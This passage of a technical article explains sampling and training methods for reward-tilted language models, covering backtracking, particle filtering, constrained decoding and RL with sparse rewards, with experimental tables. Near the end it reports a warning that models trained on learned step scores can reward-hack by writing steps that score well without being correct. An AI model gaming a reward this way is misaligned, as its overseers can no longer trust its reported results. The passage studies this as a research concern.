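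The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the sampler has to repeat it up to about H times, for a total of order H³. A known modification reduces this to order H². When H is 100 tokens, H³ is a million, compared with 4 × 10^17 complete outputs in the forbidden-letter example.

If W is accurate only on average over the tilted distribution, the guarantee is weaker. The number of steps grows as H^5, and the sampler may underweight typical outputs by a factor proportional to H.

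### What backtracking achieved in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced strings of brackets, in which 80 percent of the brackets were square. They then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets, an unusual start that it handled badly. They trained a value function on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method. Adding a token, deleting a token, or drawing a candidate token each counts as one step. The last column shows the number of steps divided by the share of correct completions.

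| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Steps per completion | Steps per correct completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 | 607 |
| Token by token, with W | 58.0% | 132 | 17 | 29 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 | 139 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 | 422 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 | 81 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. VGB's outputs are highly accurate and varied, whereas picking the best candidate for each token keeps producing nearly the same few strings. But if a program can check the results, simple token-by-token sampling finds correct completions in the fewest steps.

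The comparison leaves out the training of W. The 10,000 training completions would already contain about 280 correct ones. If only steps are counted, VGB would have to produce about 900 correct completions before its total, including training, fell below that of rejection sampling.

In a second test, the methods used the true reward for complete strings, on 12 unusual beginnings. VGB matched the true target's placement of opening brackets better than token-by-token sampling did on all 12. On 10 of them, it also needed fewer steps than rejection sampling, which took at most about 2.3 times as many. Exact rejection sampling was still practical here because the strings had only 17 tokens left to generate and the prior completed them correctly at least 1 percent of the time.

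Another experiment used a rule in place of a trained value function. The task was to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, did this in only 6 of 10,000 ordinary outputs. The rule gave zero to any text with an "e" and otherwise a value that rose with every token. Sampling token by token under this rule does not account for later tokens, and one of the resulting texts misspelled "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's texts as more coherent than those sampled token by token, across a wide range of settings for the rule.

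For a needle, VGB's guarantee requires W to track success chances of one in a million to within a constant factor. If W is the same for every unfinished prefix, the walk in effect searches at random.

### Particle filtering

VGB makes its moves one after another. Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, develops many partial outputs in parallel. It starts with N copies of the prompt and repeats three steps:

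1. Extend each partial output by a token, or a block of tokens, from the prior.
2. Give each one the weight W(new prefix) / W(old prefix).
3. Draw N partial outputs from this pool, with repetition, in proportion to their weights.

If four partial outputs have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first gets two copies on average in the next round and the last disappears.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance between the result and the tilted distribution by

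√( H² × A × (D + 1) / N )

Here A is the largest density ratio for one token, and D limits, at every length, the chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution over prefixes and the one implied by W. The bound contains no density ratio for the whole output, so the number of particles it requires grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially.

The number of particles needed can still be large. In the forbidden-letter example with 100 tokens and exact values, reducing the error bound to 0.1 takes 1.5 million particles, whereas token-by-token sampling with the same values has no error.

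Part of this gap is real. Golowich and colleagues prove that particle filtering can need on the order of √H particles even when W is perfect, because each particle's chance of being kept for the next round depends on the other particles. They fix this by applying a rejection test to each new token, so that its distribution no longer depends on the other particles. One particle is then enough when W is perfect.

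When the value estimate W is imperfect, any method that chooses its particles without looking ahead needs a number of particles that grows nearly as fast as log H, where H is the output length. This holds even if W is always within a constant factor of V and no token has a density ratio above 2. The paper's guarantees require far more particles than this lower bound, and the paper does not close the gap.

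They also tested particle filtering on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model scored the partial solutions. They ran each method 100 times per problem. With N at 32, particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems. This is a stronger finding than a higher average, which is possible even when a method does worse on many problems.

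The theory didn't explain the gain, however. On ten of the problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the scorer separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Accuracy often rose as the scorer's implied distribution moved further from the correct one. They suspect that a sharper scorer removes more wrong solutions but also loses some kinds of right ones. Such a scorer is worse for a sampler that has to reproduce the tilted distribution, but may help a user who needs only one right answer.

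When only rare outputs earn a reward and the scorer gives every prefix the same score, all the weights are equal. Each final particle is then an ordinary draw from the prior. If one such draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that any of the N particles succeeds is at most Np.

### Checking a constraint at every token

Some constraints provide their own guidance on partial outputs. For example, a parser can detect a syntax error in an unfinished database query that no continuation can fix. The usual method, token masking, checks every token in the vocabulary at each step and removes the forbidden ones. This is slow for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens unless the constraint has a form that software can preprocess.

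*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that checks only the tokens it draws. If a token breaks the constraint, the algorithm removes it from the distribution and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

Removing rejected tokens helps most when the model gives a forbidden token a high probability. If that probability is 99 percent and all other tokens are permitted, ordinary rejection sampling takes 100 draws on average, while the adaptive version takes at most two. In Lipkin and colleagues' tests on pattern matching, the adaptive version typically checked two or three tokens per step.

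A text can obey the constraint at every token and still reach a dead end. Suppose that no word may have more than five letters and the text has reached "mortg". The text hasn't broken the rule yet, but almost every likely next token would. The constraint therefore permits only a tiny share of the next-token probability, which makes this share a useful warning. Masking computes this share exactly, but an algorithm that checks only a few tokens has to estimate it.

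To estimate the permitted share, the algorithm continues until it has found a second permitted token. Let m be the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance, and n the total number it rejected. The estimate is (1 − m)/(n + 1), which on average equals the permitted share exactly. In the example with the 99 percent token, the estimate is 0.005 in most runs and 0.5 or 1 in a few, and it averages 0.01. A particle filter uses these estimates as weights, so partial outputs near a dead end tend to disappear.

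The table gives the percentage of correct results on four tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Goal inference means translating a description of a goal into a formal planning language.

| Task | Model alone | Token checks | 10 complete outputs, checked at the end | Token checks and 5 weighted particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 99.0 |
| Structured documents (JSON) | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
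| Database queries (SQL) | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| Goal inference | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 52.8 |

On pattern matching, token checks alone were about 50 times faster than masking, taking 0.13 seconds per text compared with 6.91. On goal inference, the weighted particles were more than twice as accurate as checking complete outputs, and took 2.6 seconds instead of 4.6. On database queries, the particles took almost twice as long, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The checker for database queries tests only syntax, while the score depends on whether the query returns the right data.

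The same limit applies to most rare, high-reward outputs. For an unsolved mathematical problem, a checker can reject a badly formed line, but it can't determine whether a well-formed argument will lead to a proof. The chance that a well-formed proof is also correct still depends on the model.

### Methods that need only rewards for complete outputs

A Markov chain can also sample the tilted model without scoring any partial output. QAlign (2025) follows this approach. It keeps one complete output, picks a random position in it, and lets the model rewrite everything after that position. For outputs of fixed length, it accepts the new version with probability

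min(1, exp(beta × (new reward − old reward)))

and otherwise keeps the old one. The chain needs neither Z nor r_max, and its distribution approaches the tilted one as the number of rewrites grows. With a graded reward, it can keep a good beginning and improve the end, which independent draws can't do.

The chain loses this advantage when the reward is zero except on rare successes. It accepts every rewrite as long as the current and proposed outputs both have zero reward. If the first output is drawn from the prior, rewriting its end gives another output with the same distribution. Each version therefore has probability p of being a success, and the chance of finding one among N versions is at most Np. Once the chain has a success, it can produce variants by rewriting the last few tokens, which may take much less computation than starting again.

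Other methods change how proposals are generated during the search. Sequential reward filtering puts earlier high-reward outputs in the prompt for the next attempt. Test-time training updates the model's weights while it works on a single problem. Both can use intermediate rewards. But when successes are rare and all failures get the same reward, sequential reward filtering has no high-reward output to add to the prompt until the first success, and test-time training has only equally rewarded failures to learn from.

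### Stopping weak candidates early

Speculative rejection (2024) applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished outputs. It starts with a large batch, drops the lowest-scoring candidates during generation, and returns the highest-scoring one that finishes. In the reported experiments, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 times as much computation to reach a similar reward.

A 32-fold saving is a constant factor, so it doesn't change how the cost depends on p. When p is one in a billion, it would reduce the earlier figure of $20 million per success to about $625,000, and only if the reward model never drops a candidate that would have succeeded.

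If early scores are unrelated to success, dropping candidates early increases the number of tokens needed per success. For example, discarding half of the candidates at the midpoint saves a quarter of the tokens but loses half of the successes, so each success takes 50 percent more tokens than it would without early stopping.

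## Can training replace the rejected samples?

Training can teach the model to sample from close to the tilted distribution without rejection. With a graded reward, this can take far fewer proposals than rejection sampling, because each round of training improves the proposals for the next. If the reward is zero except on rare outputs, which the model produces with probability p, the first success still takes about 1/p attempts unless the model learns from other problems or outside help.

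### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

The direct approach is to run rejection sampling on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the accepted outputs. Fine-tuning raises the average log probability that the model, q, gives to its training outputs. If those outputs come from the tilted distribution, then

average of log q = −KL(pi_beta ‖ q) − entropy of pi_beta

The entropy doesn't depend on q, so the average is highest when q is the tilted distribution. Fine-tuning therefore reaches that distribution, given enough accepted outputs and a flexible enough model.

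If we instead train the model on the top-ranked output from each set of N proposals, it learns the best-of-N distribution. This can take far fewer proposals per training output, but the model produces the highest-reward outputs less often than sampling from the tilted distribution would.

Lambert describes selecting either the best output for each prompt or the best outputs overall. In his example of five prompts with four outputs each, the five best overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The tilted distribution is defined separately for each prompt, so selecting per prompt stays closer to it. He also suggests a control run that trains on randomly chosen outputs. If training on the selected outputs doesn't give better results than the control, the reward model isn't helping.

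WebGPT and Llama 2 used this kind of selection, which Lambert notes can also follow reinforcement learning. He calls such selection one of the least documented methods in common use, so outsiders rarely know how many outputs a developer discarded. For mathematical reasoning, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as the standard method. Some developers fine-tune the model a little on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

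### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning draws outputs from the current model and makes the better ones more likely. With the KL penalty from the first section, the effective reward of an output is

R(y) = r(y) − (1/beta) log( q(y) / p0(y) )

and each update follows an estimate of

average under q of (R(y) − baseline) × gradient of log q(y)

The baseline is typically the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. Training makes outputs with rewards above the baseline more likely and the rest less likely.

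When q reaches the tilted distribution, log(q/p0) equals beta r − log Z, so every output has the same effective reward, log Z / beta. In the three-output example at beta 10, that reward is 0.36. No output scores above the baseline any more, so training stops changing the model.

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs and reinforcement learning share this endpoint, but they penalise different errors before reaching it. Fine-tuning minimises KL(pi_beta ‖ q), whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(q ‖ pi_beta). At beta 5, a model that always returns the good output has a KL(q ‖ pi_beta) of only 0.63 nats, but its KL(pi_beta ‖ q) is infinite because it never returns two of the outputs that the target contains. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore lose rare kinds of output with little increase in the divergence it is trained to minimise.

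### When does training pay for itself?

Training on accepted outputs requires discarding samples only once, instead of for every answer. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes on 10,000 accepted outputs at beta 10, where each takes 585 proposals, so collecting them takes 5.85 million proposals. If the fine-tuning itself uses as much compute as generating another million outputs, the total is equivalent to 6.85 million proposals. Each later output saves 584 proposals, so training uses less compute overall once users want more than about 11,700 outputs.

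The saving depends on how well the trained model generalises, since users send prompts that weren't in the training set. Changing the reward or beta also means training again, whereas a rejection sampler only needs a new acceptance test.

### Raising beta in stages

Training makes it worthwhile to raise beta gradually. Suppose that the model has learned the tilted distribution at b1, and the next target is the one at b2. The target's weights are

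p0 exp(b2 r) = p0 exp(b1 r) × exp((b2 − b1) r)

so the sampler accepts each proposal with probability exp((b2 − b1)(r − r_max)). Averaging this over proposals from pi_b1 gives

acceptance rate = (Z(b2) / Z(b1)) × exp(−(b2 − b1) r_max) = a(b2) / a(b1)

The acceptance rates of successive stages multiply to the full rate, a. If K stages have the same rate, each accepts a fraction a^(1/K) of its proposals. Without training, as shown earlier, the stages save nothing. If the model learns each stage perfectly, each proposal takes only one generation, whatever the stage. Training on m accepted outputs per stage then takes m × K × a^(−1/K) proposals in total, instead of the m/a needed to get m accepted outputs without stages.

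The table applies this to the normally distributed rewards from earlier, where exact sampling takes 37,000 proposals.

| Stages, K | Acceptance rate per stage | Total proposals, divided by m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 37,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 385 |
| 5 | 12% | 41 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 20 | 59% | 34 |

With 10,000 accepted outputs per stage, ten stages take about 290,000 proposals instead of 370 million. The best number of stages, K, is close to log(1/a), which is 10.5 here. Adding more stages raises the acceptance rate at each stage but increases the total number of proposals, and each stage must also be trained.

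Perfect learning is a strong assumption. If every stage gives some kind of output 10 percent less probability than it should, that output has 35 percent of its correct share after ten stages. Reinforcement learning is much like many tiny stages, since it always samples from the latest version of the model, so its errors can build up too.

### Why stages don't help with a needle

For a needle with p at one in a million and beta at 20, ten equal stages would each accept about a quarter of their proposals. Despite this acceptance rate, the needle is harder than the graded case. The first stage has to raise the success probability from one in a million to four in a million, and the model can't learn even this small increase from outputs that contain no success.

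As shown earlier, each accepted success takes 1/p proposals on average, whatever the value of beta. In the first stage, that is about a million proposals, of which about 251,000 are accepted. A training set of 10,000 accepted outputs therefore has a 96 percent chance of containing no success. If it contains none, it is an ordinary sample of the prior's failures, because every failure has the same chance of being accepted. Fine-tuning on that sample leaves the model where it started, so the second stage has the same problem as the first.

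Once a success turns up, training can make it common. If about one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer who wants a thousand successes then needs about a million attempts instead of a billion. This is valuable for a behaviour that users want repeatedly, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single proof, because the first success already solves the problem.

### Batches without a success

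Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. When the reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the success probability p, and its gradient is

gradient of p = p × (average gradient of log q over successes)

Even the exact gradient is tiny when p is tiny. GRPO estimates it from groups of attempts, and a group in which every attempt fails has no reward differences to learn from, as with the hard maths problems earlier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". With p at one in a million and 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

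*ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty, if there is one, then remains in the update, and it pulls the model back towards the prior. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such updates may even undo learning on hard prompts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems with only failed attempts and the model's relative performance. This doesn't show that these problems caused the poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more often.

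### How many successes does training need?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained models of about 10 million parameters from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. In some games the key never works, and the player has to switch to a hammer after a few failures. The researchers could set the models' initial probability of switching by controlling how often the training games showed the switch.

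Each run then trained a model with GRPO, using 102,400 attempts and no KL penalty. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned it. Those runs reduced the switch's remaining probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won.

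| Expected successful groups | Runs that learn to switch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 80 | 90% |

With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted from the count. The obstacle was therefore too few attempts. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned.

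For small p, the number of successful groups is roughly the number of attempts times p, so 35 successful groups take about 35/p attempts. If p is one in a million, that is 35 million attempts. The figure of 35 comes from tiny models and changes with the learning rate and other settings, so it may be very different for a large model.

These runs also show how training can avoid the average of 1/p samples that rejection sampling needs per success. In most runs, the model learned to switch either for all nine rules tested or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because successes on the other rules had taught it a general habit. A rejection sampler can't use successes on other prompts.

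### Learning to find rare bad outputs

To find outputs that a chatbot should never produce, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) draws proposals from a model trained to make such rare outputs common. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one, which happens less often as the chatbot improves.

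Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model as the proposal. Its target is the chatbot's distribution multiplied by exp(−beta r), which favours low rewards. For each prompt, the method does the following:

1. Draw several outputs from the proposal model.
2. Weight each output by its target weight divided by its probability under the proposal model, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
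3. Use the weighted outputs to move the proposal model towards its target.
4. Use the same outputs to lower their probability under the chatbot, alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning update on the chatbot's own outputs.

In a toy test with two-token outputs, the experimenters could calculate the total probability of a list of swear words exactly. With standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off, while RePULSe kept lowering it. The average reward was almost the same across methods.

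They also trained chatbots with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe takes about twice the computation per step, so they gave it half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad outputs, although the smaller model showed this advantage only where bad outputs were already rare. Attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to the prompt also seemed to succeed less often, but the test covered only ten prompts.

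Zhao and colleagues are concerned about failures as rare as one in a million, but their experiments dealt with more common ones. One of their measures covers the worst 0.01 percent of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3 percent of the larger model's. They chose these percentages so that the rewards would be similar to those of the outputs they counted as bad.

RePULSe also depends on a graded reward. Zhao and colleagues tried a target that contained only outputs below a reward threshold, and it worked less well. They suspect this is partly because there is no signal when no sample falls below the threshold. Raising beta gradually didn't help. They expect the proposal model to learn slowly if the original chatbot rarely produces bad outputs, which is the same condition that defeats rejection sampling.

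### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The usual test compares the trained and original models' coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the trained model solves more problems with one attempt but the original model catches up at large k, training has mostly made existing solutions more common. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites several studies with this result.

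*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. With sampling, the original model solved 23.5 percent of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. So training hadn't created these solutions, but successes this common are little evidence about rare ones.

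On the other side, *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and the resulting model solved three problems from a 2025 maths competition that neither the original model nor one trained with GRPO solved.

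Some of the disagreement is about what it means to say a model "can solve" a problem. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out, every correct solution has a nonzero probability under any language model, so the question is what a model can solve with limited computation. *KARL*'s result is roughly what an eightfold increase in a small p would produce. That is a large improvement, but if p started at one in a million, it would still take an average of 125,000 attempts to get one success.

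The effect of reinforcement learning on coverage also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lowered coverage at 32 attempts when it followed supervised fine-tuning, but raised coverage when applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint.

Exact tilting cannot lower coverage, because with a reward of 0 or 1 it multiplies the odds of success by exp(beta) on every prompt. At beta 5, a success probability of 0.1 percent becomes 12.9 percent, and coverage at 256 attempts rises from 23 percent to nearly 100 percent. If training lowers coverage, the model has failed to match the tilted distribution on some prompts, and a rejection sampler with the original prior would do better on those prompts.

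*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new solutions from steps that the model sometimes gets right. Suppose a proof has six steps and the model gets each right 10 percent of the time. It completes the proof once in a million attempts on average. If training on the separate steps raises each rate to 90 percent, the model completes the whole proof 53 percent of the time. This avoids drawing the 1/p samples that rejection sampling needs on average for each success, but someone has to supply problems that reward the separate steps.

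### Easier tasks, demonstrations and partial credit

The usual remedies for a needle reward are to raise p by training on easier tasks before the hard one, or to make the reward graded. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. Four reinforcement learning methods never got a reward. Two of them score intermediate steps by completing the path many times, but all those completions failed too.

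When half of the training problems were easier, with five branches of five nodes, the same kind of training reached about 85 percent on the hard task. Two other kinds of easier problem taught the model habits that don't work on the large graph. With two branches of five nodes, it learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

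Demonstrations can raise p more directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on solutions written with a stronger model's help. They used 20 problems per round, half of which the model hadn't solved in 256 attempts. After three rounds, coverage at 256 attempts on three maths benchmarks had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. That average combines results ranging from a loss of 18 points for a Llama model on one benchmark to a gain of 24 for Qwen3-8B on another. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning alone did better than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

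*MAG* (2026) trains agents to use websites. While expert demonstrations were available for its tasks, nearly every group gave a learning signal. After the demonstrations ran out, only the few tasks that the agent sometimes solved still gave one.

A demonstration can also be partial. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a known solution and adjusts the starting point to keep the success rate useful for training. For the earlier string of 131 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, supplying the first 100 tokens raises p from one in a million to 3.8 percent. The method needs a known solution, so it can prepare a model for an unsolved problem only by training it on solved ones.

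Partial credit rewards a model for incomplete solutions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in an invented programming language. The original model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.

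Training then switched to the original all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a success about every 13 steps. Partial credit was needed only to make successes common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

Test cases are a fairly safe source of partial credit, because a program must still pass all of them to earn the final reward. For proofs and other long arguments, the intermediate scores often come from a learned model. *VeriGate* warns that using these scores as the reward makes reward hacking likely, since the model being trained can learn to write steps that score well without leading to a correct answer.
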